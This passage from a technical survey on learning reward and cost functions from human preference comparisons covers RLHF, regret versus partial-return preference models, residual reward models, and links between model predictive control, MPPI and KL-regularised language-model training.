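Engineers cannot compute this optimum directly because there are too many possible answers. They usually approximate it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous version. Many small updates could still add up to a large change, but the penalty restricts the total distance because the reference policy stays fixed.

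In this pipeline, engineers fit the reward model before optimising the policy, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels throughout. The penalty partly compensates for the lack of new labels by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was probably trained on.

### Automatic checks and model-written judgements

Liu and colleagues still described this pipeline as the standard one in 2026, alongside one-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation, which do not use a separate reward model. Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, and the survey lists two extensions that change the source.

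In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a language model makes judgements that people would otherwise make. If it compares pairs of answers, the rest of the pipeline can stay the same, with a reward model fitted to the labels by binary classification. Labels become plentiful. This weakens the original reason for using a reward model, which was that judgements were scarce. But the reward model then learns the judging model's preferences, including any systematic mistakes, and more labels do not correct these.

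*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* replaces the learned score with an automatic check. For example, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. This method doesn't learn a preference, so it needs no comparisons or Bradley–Terry model. A control engineer is in a similar position when they can measure performance and only have to search for good settings.

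The three sources suit different tasks. An automatic check is better when the goal is correctness and a program can verify it, because the check does not depend on how well a network generalises from a limited set of labels. It is little use for politeness, tone or creativity, which Liu and colleagues give as examples of goals with no single correct answer. Someone or something still has to judge these. A task can involve both kinds of goal, since a proof can be correct but badly explained.

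Pairwise comparisons are still used for evaluation as well. In arena-style tests, judges compare answers from two models, and the results determine the models' ranking. Each score applies to a whole model instead of an answer, and it doesn't have to be used to train a policy.

### Starting from a rough reward

Recent work in robotics has concentrated on getting more from each label. One idea is to start with a reward that is only roughly right. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, define the reward for state $s$ and action $a$ as

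$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big),$$

where $r^0$ is the rough reward and $r'$ is a correction that a neural network learns from comparisons. The rough reward can be an engineer's guess, such as minus the distance between the robot's hand and the object. It can also come from demonstrations, or from a language model that writes a reward function as computer code. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues used nearly the same construction to tune an automated car.

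Cao and colleagues compared this with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that stores the policy's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real robot arm, with these success rates:

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | With a rough reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a block | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
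| Push a block | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a block and move it to a target | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a block and move it to a target | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The rough reward made little difference to the final result on the two easier tasks, but it was decisive on the hardest. A policy that never gets near the block produces clips that are almost equally bad, so comparing them gives almost no information about how to lift it. A reward for approaching the block probably gets the policy past this stage.

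The rough reward does not have to be good. In two simulated tasks, policies trained on the rough rewards alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent after correction. The method also reached 100 per cent when the researchers reversed the sign of the rough reward. The correction network receives the rough reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. A rough reward also gave some protection against mistaken labels. When 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, the method starting from an engineer's guess at the reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at pressing a button, while a comparable method without a rough reward succeeded in 16 per cent. With 15 per cent wrong, the figures fell to 46 and 2 per cent.

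A formula supplied the labels in all these tests. The robot arm's policies received 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 6,000 by step 600,000. In a separate simulation, five volunteers supplied the labels, with 400 comparisons used to teach a robot to open a window. The rough reward again led to faster learning and higher success than PEBBLE. However, the interface showed each clip's total reward above the animation as a reference. The volunteers did not have to follow it, but their answers may not show what people would choose without it.

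### Questions that are easier to answer

Another approach is to choose clips that people can tell apart. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, point out that a network can be very uncertain about a clip in which the robot hardly moves, although a person could say little about it. Their method first selects pairs of clips in which the robot's hand moves a lot, then keeps the pairs in which the direction of movement differs most between the two clips. The method also gives the policy a bonus for visiting situations that are common in the labelled clips but that the policy has rarely visited.

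On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door, adding both parts raised the average success rate of PEBBLE from 53 to 86 per cent and that of a stronger method from 54 to 97 per cent. These improvements come from the bonus as well as the choice of questions. A formula supplied the labels in these simulations, so the results cannot confirm that the chosen clips are easier for people to judge. If they are, the benefit could be larger with human judges.

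*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) learns from comparisons without asking people to make them. It uses recorded ratings from 50 people, who each scored a policy continuously as they watched it learn simple visual games. Similar behaviour often received very different ratings. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward a policy for exploring early in training but later expect it to reach the goal. They therefore compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's standard has probably not changed. Ten ratings in that time make 45 pairs, and two ratings that differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as a tie. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs led to better policies than predicting the ratings directly, provided the person's feedback was good. Combining the reward models of all 50 people made the method more robust, and in the more complex games the combined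 model did better than a detailed reward written by experts. The study supports the argument that people find it hard to keep to a fixed scale, and shows that an engineer can sometimes deal with this after the ratings have been collected.

### Giving reasons

A label alone doesn't show why a person made a choice, as in the example of the South African president. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" when they compared two routes of a simulated off-road robot. Both routes had the same start, goal and obstacles. They trained the reward model to predict the reasons as well as the choice, which should push it towards features that people considered. They then added the learned reward, multiplied by a small weight, to an ordinary reward for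 reaching the goal without a collision.

They collected 350 comparisons and also tested a regulariser that discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. Three judges then compared routes without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward model fitted with | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Judges' preference, weight 0.1 | Judges' preference, weight 0.2 |
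|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and regulariser | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and regulariser | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reasons clearly helped a reward model that otherwise had only the choices. In a separate test, a policy trained without any learned reward succeeded in 67.5 per cent of trials, so the choices alone seem to have added nothing to the robot's success rate. But the regulariser helped at least as much as the reasons did, and with the regulariser in place, adding reasons improved success at one weight and reduced it at the other. An engineer with a few hundred labels should therefore probably try stronger regularisation first, which requires no extra work from the people who compare the routes.

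## What the person is assumed to compare

Both fields predict a person's choice from totals, either the cost of a whole run or the summed reward of a clip. The prediction can be wrong if one run began in a worse situation than the other, or if a clip ends just before something important happens. The risk is greater in deep reinforcement learning, where clips usually begin in different situations.

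### Pairing runs by starting state

El Hasnaouy and colleagues have the expert compare only runs that start from the same state. Otherwise, a run that started at the target would beat any run that had to reach it, and the expert's answer would give no information about how good the other run was, given where it started.

The answer is also almost useless for fitting the weights. A system resting at its target has zero cost under any positive definite $Q$ and $R$, and every other run has a higher cost, so every candidate cost function predicts the answer correctly. Fitting to this answer can only increase the weights, because larger weights make a correct prediction more confident.

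Krupa and colleagues had not followed this rule a year earlier. This probably did little harm, because the labels came from a formula that applied the same criterion wherever a run began. A human expert might make allowances for a bad start, and interpreting the answer with a model that compares totals would then give the wrong result.

To follow the rule, an engineer has to put the system into the same state twice, which is easy in simulation but may be slow or impossible on a real plant. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset their systems to an arbitrary state. They add that in a high-dimensional system, a randomly chosen state may be unreachable, and good behaviour occupies only a small part of the space. They acknowledge that different starting states make the answers harder to interpret, but point to their results as evidence that the policies learn anyway. However,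 a simulator can usually restore a saved state, so researchers could often start two clips from the same moment of a run.

Language models resemble control systems in this respect, because the shared prompt is a common starting state. Repeating it costs almost nothing.

### Partial return and regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question whether people compare segments by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within a segment. They propose that people respond instead to *regret*, which measures how much worse the decisions in a segment were than the best ones available.

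Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that any policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ with $k$ steps is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

An optimal action adds nothing to this sum, and any other action adds the reward that it gave up. If the system has no randomness, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

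$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The sum of $r_t$ is the partial return. Regret also depends on how promising the situation was at the start and at the end. The choice probabilities come from the same logistic formula as in control, with regret in place of cost.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of $-2$, so a person who judges by partial return has no reason to prefer either. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because in the second the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started.

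Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall. In the second, it escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a penalty and the coming crash has not happened yet. Most people would probably prefer the second clip.

Luck also affects the two measures differently. If a lottery ticket wins, a person who judges by partial return prefers buying it to not buying it, but a person who judges by regret still prefers not buying it, because buying a ticket loses money on average.

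### When the two measures agree

Knox and colleagues point out a special case that connects the two fields. Regret and partial return give identical choice probabilities if the system has no randomness and both segments begin in the same state and end in terminal states, after which no more reward is available. The value of the starting state is the same for both segments and cancels, and the value of a terminal state is zero, so only the difference in partial return remains.

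El Hasnaouy and colleagues' rule provides the common start, and their simulated system has no randomness. A controlled system has no terminal state in the usual sense, but its target serves the same purpose because a system at rest there incurs no further cost.

The toy car shows how much the starting state matters. Its speed error follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and both weights are 1. The lowest cost of bringing an error $x$ to zero, with no limit on time, is $V(x)=1.618\,x^2$. The best controller removes 61.8 per cent of the error at every step. Now compare three runs:

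- Resting at 0 costs nothing.
- Going from 2 to 0 in a single step costs $2^2+2^2=8$.
- The best possible run from 2 costs 6.47.

The regret of a run is its cost minus the lowest possible cost from its starting state. The regret is 0 for resting and for the best run, and 1.53 for the single step.

| Comparison | Chance of preferring the first run, by partial return | Chance of preferring the first run, by regret |
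|---|---|---|
| Resting or the best run from 2 | 99.8% | 50% |
| Resting or the single step from 2 | 99.97% | 82% |
| The best run or the single step, both from 2 | 82% | 82% |

A run that stays at rest nearly always has a higher partial return than one that recovers, even if the recovery is perfect. A perfect recovery and a run at rest have equal regret, because neither controller could have done better. If the runs start in the same state, partial return and regret agree exactly.

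A program that assumes the wrong model can distort the weights. Suppose the person judges by regret and is evenly split between resting and the best run. A program that assumes partial return can reproduce that split only by lowering both weights towards zero, so that the two runs have the same cost. Comparisons between runs from the same start push the weights back up, and the fit ends in a compromise that matches neither kind of answer well. Comparing only runs from the same start avoids this, because the two models make the same predictions for those pairs if the runs are long enough.

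### Runs that stop early

A recording of fixed length may stop before the system settles. For two runs with the same start, the difference in regret is then

$$\big[J(A)+V(x_N^A)\big]-\big[J(B)+V(x_N^B)\big],$$

where $J$ is the cost of the recorded part and $V(x_N)$ the lowest cost of finishing the job from the last state. The starting state has cancelled, but the final states have not.

Suppose the car starts with an error of 2 and the recording lasts one step. Doing nothing has a cost of 4, while going straight to the target has a cost of 8. A person who judges by partial return prefers doing nothing 98 per cent of the time. But the car that did nothing still has an error of 2, and removing it will add at least 6.47 to the cost. The totals are then 10.47 for doing nothing and 8 for going to the target, so a person who judges by regret prefers the car that moved 92 per cent of the time.

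A terminal cost could account for the difference. Neither group makes this argument, which is an inference from their formulas. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and no active constraints, $V(x)$ equals $x^\top P x$, where $P$ is the terminal weight that an engineer can calculate from $Q$ and $R$ to keep the loop stable. If the cost of each run includes this term, a model that compares total costs becomes the regret model for runs with the same start. In the example, a terminal weight of 1.618 gives the correct totals of 10.47 and 8.

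Krupa and colleagues' fitted cost has no terminal term, and its sum stops just before the last state. Adding a terminal term, or calculating El Hasnaouy and colleagues' $P$ instead of fitting it, would therefore make the answers easier to interpret, as well as helping with stability. With constraints or a non-linear system, $V$ is generally not quadratic, so a quadratic terminal cost would only approximate it.

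The correction is small if most runs settle before the recording ends, as they did in Krupa and colleagues' settling-time data. It probably matters much more for clips of one or two seconds, which often end in the middle of a behavior.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask whether a person's answers contain enough information to recover the right behaviour. They imagine an unlimited number of answers about every possible pair of segments of a given length. A preference model is *identifiable* if every reward function that fits those answers as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the reward that produced them.

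They prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without errors in the answers. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the segments the person ranks highest are exactly the optimal ones. Those segments show which actions are optimal in each state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies.

The partial return model is not identifiable if people make no errors. In one counterexample, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize is more than 10. A person who compares partial returns ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers cannot show which action is better. A person who compares regret would prefer gambling to playing safe if the prize were 11, even when the gamble lost, but would prefer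 playing safe if the prize were 9, even when the gamble won. As discussed earlier, an ordering is insufficient for choosing between gambles for the same reason.

Another counterexample involves no randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly, for a reward of $-10$, or by a two-step detour. If each step of the detour has a reward of $-4$, the detour is better, with a total of $-8$. If each has a reward of $-6$, the direct exit is better. But people who compare single steps would give the same answers in both cases, because each detour step has a higher reward than the direct exit. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any fixed segment length.

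Errors in the answers can resolve these two cases, but not the ambiguity described earlier about a constant added to the reward at every step. In the task with a goal, such a constant could make the best policy avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues saw a severe form of this problem in their experiments, and suggest that it partly explains why researchers often make every run the same length.

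These results are a reason to want people to compare by regret, but they matter less for control. A quadratic cost has no constant term, so it cannot reward a car for staying away from its target. A controller that plans $N$ steps ahead chooses among runs of that length from the same state, so comparing such runs gives the ordering it needs. The theorems also assume that people follow the model, and whether they do is a separate question.

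### How people answered

Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses 1 point on an ordinary square and 2 on a brick square, and some squares have coins or roadblocks. The researchers taught people these values as amounts of money and let them drive the van. They then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

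They collected answers from 143 people, but excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of understanding and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers. The researchers then gave each model the game's true rewards, adjusted only the scale of those rewards to fit some of the answers, and measured how well the model predicted the rest.

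| Model of the person | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, although neither predicted them very well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict different answers, so the gap between the models would probably be smaller for randomly chosen pairs.

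In the last model in the table, the best-fitting weights are 0.94 on the value of the final state and $-0.53$ on the value of the starting state, relative to a weight of 1 on partial return. Regret implies weights of 1 and $-1$. People therefore gave the final state's value almost as much weight as regret implies, but gave the starting state's value only about half as much.

This supports the same-start rule better than the argument about a system at rest does. If the proportions carried over to the toy car, a person would prefer resting to the best run from 2 about 95 per cent of the time, rather than 99.8 or 50. An engineer is unlikely to know exactly how much allowance a particular expert makes, but comparing only runs with the same starting state removes that allowance from the comparison, whatever its size. The near-full weight on the final state is a reason to include a terminal cost.

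Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not change any model's loss in this study. It may still be useful when people answer quickly and researchers do not exclude inattentive participants.

The regret model, which described people better, also tended to produce better policies. When the researchers divided the answers into sets of at least 181, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. With only the first batch of pairs, the partial return model's policies did worse than driving at random, so the researchers collected a second batch specifically to help that model. The new batch included comparisons between segments that finished the game at different times, which give information about the reward per step.

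Regret is harder to use. Whenever the program adjusts the reward, the optimal values change, and recalculating them requires solving a complete planning problem. Knox and colleagues approximated them using policies prepared in advance for 70 other reward functions. Even with only six numbers to learn, the loss fluctuated during training. They leave the extension to deep reinforcement learning to future work. Regret would probably be easier to use in linear control, where standard software can recalculate $P$ almost instantly after each change to $Q$ and $R$.

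### Changing how people compare

Researchers can try to get people to compare segments the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how people already compare them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They tried to change only how people used their values to compare two segments, not the values themselves.

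In one experiment, the researchers showed people each segment's partial return or regret. This requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't a practical method, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, and in a variation, people learned in one game and then gave their preferences in a different one. In the last experiment, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

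| Change | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching people to calculate it | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching it in one game, then asking about another | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | Small but significant | Small, could be chance |

The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the other experiments had only nine or ten. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and those people reported more difficulty concentrating. People in that experiment who received no special training already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

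Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would take lucky outcomes into account. Instead, the question moved their preferences significantly towards regret, which disregards luck.

People who follow the assumed model more closely do not always provide more useful labels. In most experiments, the reward the program learned improved when people followed the model more closely, but teaching them to calculate partial return led to worse rewards than not teaching them. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problem, since following the partial return rule more closely does not add the information that the rule leaves out.

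Christiano and colleagues had in effect steered their contractors towards partial return. The instructions asked for the clip "in which better things happen" and told contractors to consider only events they had witnessed. In the Atari games, they were to ignore whether one player had more lives or had reached a later level. If the player had died before the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, being near the dot for a while and then far away was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A sum of squared distances would give the same ranking.

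Even so, the contractors do not seem to have judged by totals alone. In Enduro, they rewarded progress towards overtaking another car, even though a clip could end before the player passed it. One would expect this if people consider where a clip leaves the player, as they did in the delivery game.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, most programs in deep reinforcement learning fit the wrong model, yet they often work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

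The *optimal advantage* of an action is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages. A program that assumes partial return fits a number to each step and sums them over the segment. If the person's answers are based on regret, the numbers that best predict them are optimal advantages, but the program treats these numbers as rewards.

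For the toy car with unit weights, the optimal advantage is

$$A^*(x,u)=-2.618\,(u+0.618\,x)^2.$$

It penalises any departure from the best input, $u=-0.618x$. A policy that maximises this number at each step, without planning ahead, is therefore optimal.

Using the exact advantage as a reward also gives the right policy. Since the best action always earns 0 and every other action earns less, no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and only optimal policies reach 0. This is true whatever the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. Training can also be faster, because each reward immediately reflects the long-term consequences of an action. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the fitted advantage than with the true reward.

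Problems arise when the fit is imperfect and the best action in some states no longer scores exactly 0. If an agent can return to a state by a loop of actions whose fitted scores add up to slightly more than 0, a policy that maximises the total score will repeat the loop for ever instead of finishing the task. If all loops add up to less than 0, the policy will try to finish even when it should keep going. In 75 of 1,080 training runs with simulated answers, treating the fitted function as a reward performed differently from choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which approach did better.

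A partial remedy is to add steps after a task ends, in which nothing happens and the reward is zero, and to include them in some of the compared segments. This gives the program a fixed zero to measure other scores against. In the simulations, it moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues still warn against relying on the partial return model, because it often introduces an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

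An advantage is also a poor substitute for a reward if the system changes. Suppose the toy car gets an engine twice as strong, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+2u_t$. The best input is now $-0.414x$, but the old advantage is still highest at $-0.618x$, and a controller that uses that input has a cost 21 per cent higher than the minimum. Planning with the new model does not help, because the old inputs still score 0, the maximum, at every step. The original cost, with weights of 1, gives the right input once the engineer updates the model. The quadratic costs in the control papers contain no product of state and input, so they cannot take the form of such an advantage.

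For language models, the mistake may be harmless. Engineers usually treat each answer as a complete task, even in a conversation with many turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. This is hard to justify if the fitted score is a reward, because a good answer may improve the rest of the conversation. But if people judge answers by regret, the score is an advantage that already includes those later effects, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The program is the same under both interpretations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that most language-model training deals with single decisions, where the two preference models are effectively the same. The difference could reappear if people begin to compare whole conversations or long sequences of actions.

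### What the person can see

All these models assume that the person can observe everything the score depends on. Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks whose standard reward includes a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that motors apply at the joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torques directly, so a reward that depends on them does not represent human preferences well.

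The control studies kept the forces in their criteria. In El Hasnaouy and colleagues' test, peak force broke the tie in 35 of the 101 wins by the controller trained on pairs from the pool. A formula can take the forces from the data, but a person watching three masses move on springs would probably have to guess them.

The difference could be large. Krupa and colleagues' controller pushed more than twice as hard without the rule about peak force, and a judge who sees only the motion might teach a controller to do the same. An engineer could show the expert a chart of the forces, though this suits a trained operator better than a contractor. The engineer could also constrain the forces, or add a fixed penalty on them to the learned cost, so that people judge only what they can see.

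Judging by regret also requires the person to recognise what a good decision would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when people lack expertise. Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before comparing clips, because short clips often do not show what a game is about. An experienced plant operator could probably recognise a good recovery from a bad start, but may not know how much better an optimal controller would have done.

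### Testing both conventions on one system

The control studies used formulas instead of people, and the studies of regret used a grid game, so neither shows how an expert compares runs of a controlled system. The delivery data could provide a first test without new labels, because they include both pairs with the same start and pairs with different starts. Researchers could measure how well each model predicts each group.

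To settle the matter for control, researchers would need human labels on one system under both conventions. The three masses would suit this because the simulation can start from any state. The same judges would compare complete runs from a common start and short clips from different starts, and they would see a chart of the forces in half of the cases. Researchers would fit one cost function to each set of labels, using both partial return and regret, and ask other people to compare the resulting controllers.

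The most informative pairs would compare a system at rest with an excellent recovery from a bad start. If judges almost always chose the system at rest, comparing totals would be an adequate model of their choices, even for clips with different starts. If judges were evenly split, a model based on regret could use those clips, and engineers would not need to reset the system for each pair. A result in between, which seems more likely given the delivery game, would be a reason to pair runs that start from the same state wherever the system allows it.

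## What the learned score does once the system is running

Once a score has been fitted to people's comparisons, it still has to affect what the system does. A predictive controller with a learned cost keeps minimising that cost as it runs, while a trained policy or a set of tuned settings no longer needs the score. (A tuned predictive controller also minimises a cost, but that cost is the engineer's own formula with the weights that the search found.) This difference affects how easily an engineer can add a limit, adapt to a changed system or examine the objective.

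| | Learned-cost MPC | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | A model, the learned cost and an optimiser | The policy |
| Work at each step | Solving an optimisation problem | Evaluating one network |
| To impose a new limit | Add a constraint | Clip the action, or retrain |
| When the system changes | Update the model | Usually retrain |
| To examine the objective | Evaluate the running cost | Evaluate the reward model, if someone kept it |

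### When the actuator weakens

Suppose the toy car has learned weights of $q=3$ and $r=1$, and its controller plans two steps ahead. The cost counts the present state and the next one but not the last, like the cost that Krupa and colleagues fitted. The second input can then only add to the cost, so the controller sets it to zero. From an error of 1, the present state adds 3 whatever the controller does, so the best first input is the one that minimises $3(1+u)^2+u^2$, which is $-0.75$. (The earlier two-step examples also counted the last state, which would give $-0.79$.) Suppose an engineer has also trained a policy on this cost, and that it too removes three quarters of the error at each step.

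Suppose the actuator loses half its effect, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+0.5\,u_t$. Once the engineer updates the model, the predictive controller minimises $3(1+0.5u)^2+u^2$ and applies $-0.857$. The policy still applies $-0.75$ until someone retrains it. Leaving out the fixed first term, the cost is 1.714 for the controller and 1.734 for the policy.

The difference is only about 1 per cent. If both keep running until the error is gone, it grows to about 5 per cent of the total cost, because the policy also corrects too little at every later step. Feedback makes up for most of the actuator's lost strength. An actuator that becomes stronger is more dangerous. If its effect triples, the policy turns an error of 1 into $-1.25$, and the error keeps growing. The predictive controller with an updated model applies $-0.32$ and leaves an error of 0.04.

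All of this depends on the updated model. With the old one, the predictive controller also applies $-0.75$ and is just as unstable when the effect triples. A person or program has to detect that the measured speeds no longer match the predicted ones. A policy could adapt without retraining if it had been trained with actuators of many strengths and could infer the strength from recent observations, but the engineer would have to plan for that before training.

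The labels can also go out of date. In the original car, an input of $-0.75$ changes the speed by 0.75, so a person who disliked large inputs may have objected to the effort or to the lurch. Once the actuator weakens, the same input changes the speed by less. The best input is then $-0.857$ if the person minded the effort, but $-1.5$ if they minded the lurch, because the penalty then belongs on the change in speed. The old labels fit both costs equally well, so the engineer needs new comparisons on the weakened car, or at least an explanation of the old ones.

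### Limits, inspection and tests

A limit on the input is easy to add in either field. A predictive controller can obey one without new labels, as in the earlier example, and an engineer can clip the input from a policy to the permitted range. Clipping works less well for limits on later states. A car that must stay ten metres behind another has to brake well before the gap closes, and a policy that has not learned to do so may have the car going too fast by the time clipping starts. In a predictive controller, the constraint affects the whole plan, so Krupa and colleagues could learn a cost from runs that ignored the force limits and still enforce them.

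The engineer can also work out why the controller rejected a plan. Going straight to the target in the original car has a cost of 1, all from the input. The chosen plan has a cost of 0.75, with 0.56 from the input and 0.19 from the remaining error. This explains the controller's choice but not necessarily the expert's, since very different weights can produce similar behaviour. A researcher can make the same comparison with a reward model, but it only shows what training rewarded, and the policy may have learned something else.

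If the model is accurate, every plan the optimiser returns satisfies the constraints, although stability requires further conditions. A policy usually has no such guarantee, but the policy is a fixed function, so test results remain valid until someone changes the network or the system. Changing one weight in a predictive controller can alter its behaviour everywhere, so the engineer should then repeat the tests.

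Planning also takes time. In the overtaking trial described earlier, the slowest plan took 95 per cent of the time available. Quadratic costs with linear models are relatively quick to minimise, but a neural network used as the cost can take much longer and may have many local minima.

### The same exponential weights

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) avoids some of these difficulties by sampling. The computer draws many random input sequences, simulates each one, and averages them with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. It needs no derivatives, so the cost can jump, for instance at the edge of a track. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) ran such a controller 40 times a second on a graphics processor and used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps.

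The weights come from the same optimisation problem as the one for training a language model. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of plan $i$ under some reference, $s_i$ its score, and $p_i$ the probability to choose. The aim is a high average score without moving far from the reference:

$$\max_p\;\sum_i p_i s_i-\lambda\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\rho_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\lambda$ is the *temperature*. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one plan to another cannot improve the total. This requires $s_i-\lambda\log(p_i/\rho_i)$ to be the same for every plan, which leads to the exponential form already given for the best language-model policy:

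$$p_i=\frac{\rho_i\,e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j \rho_j\,e^{s_j/\lambda}}.$$

Williams and colleagues prove this for continuous input sequences, where the score is the negative of the cost. They compare the reference to a Bayesian prior. For a language model, the plans are answers to a prompt, the reference is the reference policy, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength $\tau$. Bakshi and Bose (2026) state in *Goodhart in the Planner* that the MPPI weights solve the language-model objective.

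The weight on the toy car's inputs does the same job as the penalty that keeps a language model near its reference policy. Suppose the car's inputs vary randomly around a commanded value $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference is the same random variation around zero. The divergence between the two is $u^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.5$, multiplying the divergence by $\lambda$ gives $u^2$, which is the car's penalty on inputs when $r=1$. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) makes the general point that a quadratic control cost can be a divergence from the uncontrolled system.

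An example with only four allowed inputs shows what the weights do. The reference already includes the penalty on inputs, so the score has to penalize only the remaining error.

| Input | Share under the reference | Cost of remaining error | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0% | 3 | 0.9% |
| −0.5 | 34.6% | 0.75 | 49.1% |
| −1 | 7.7% | 0 | 49.1% |
| −1.5 | 0.6% | 0.75 | 0.9% |

The weighted average is $-0.75$, the same as the exact solution. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 without changing $\sigma$ reduces the penalty on inputs and moves the exact solution to $-0.94$.

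In practice, few sequences drawn around zero would be any good, so the computer draws them around its current plan and corrects the weights. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) gives the correction formula as part of a method that combines MPPI with value-based reinforcement learning.

After the weighting, MPPI applies the average plan, whereas a language model has to draw a single answer because answers can't be averaged. Averaging can also fail for robots. For example, if half the good plans pass a pillar on the left and half pass it on the right, the average plan hits the pillar.

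The two approaches also differ in when the computation happens. Bakshi and Bose's planner compares 256 plans of 20 steps each, so it evaluates the reward 5,120 times before every action. Training a language model takes far more computation, but its parameters then store an approximate solution for every prompt.

### Planning while the labels last

Reinforcement learning can also keep the planner. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) first let a simulated robot explore, then train a network to predict how its actions change the state. Next, they train a reward network from comparisons and use both networks in MPC. The behaviours for comparison come from the planner's candidate plans, so a person can reject a plan before the robot tries it.

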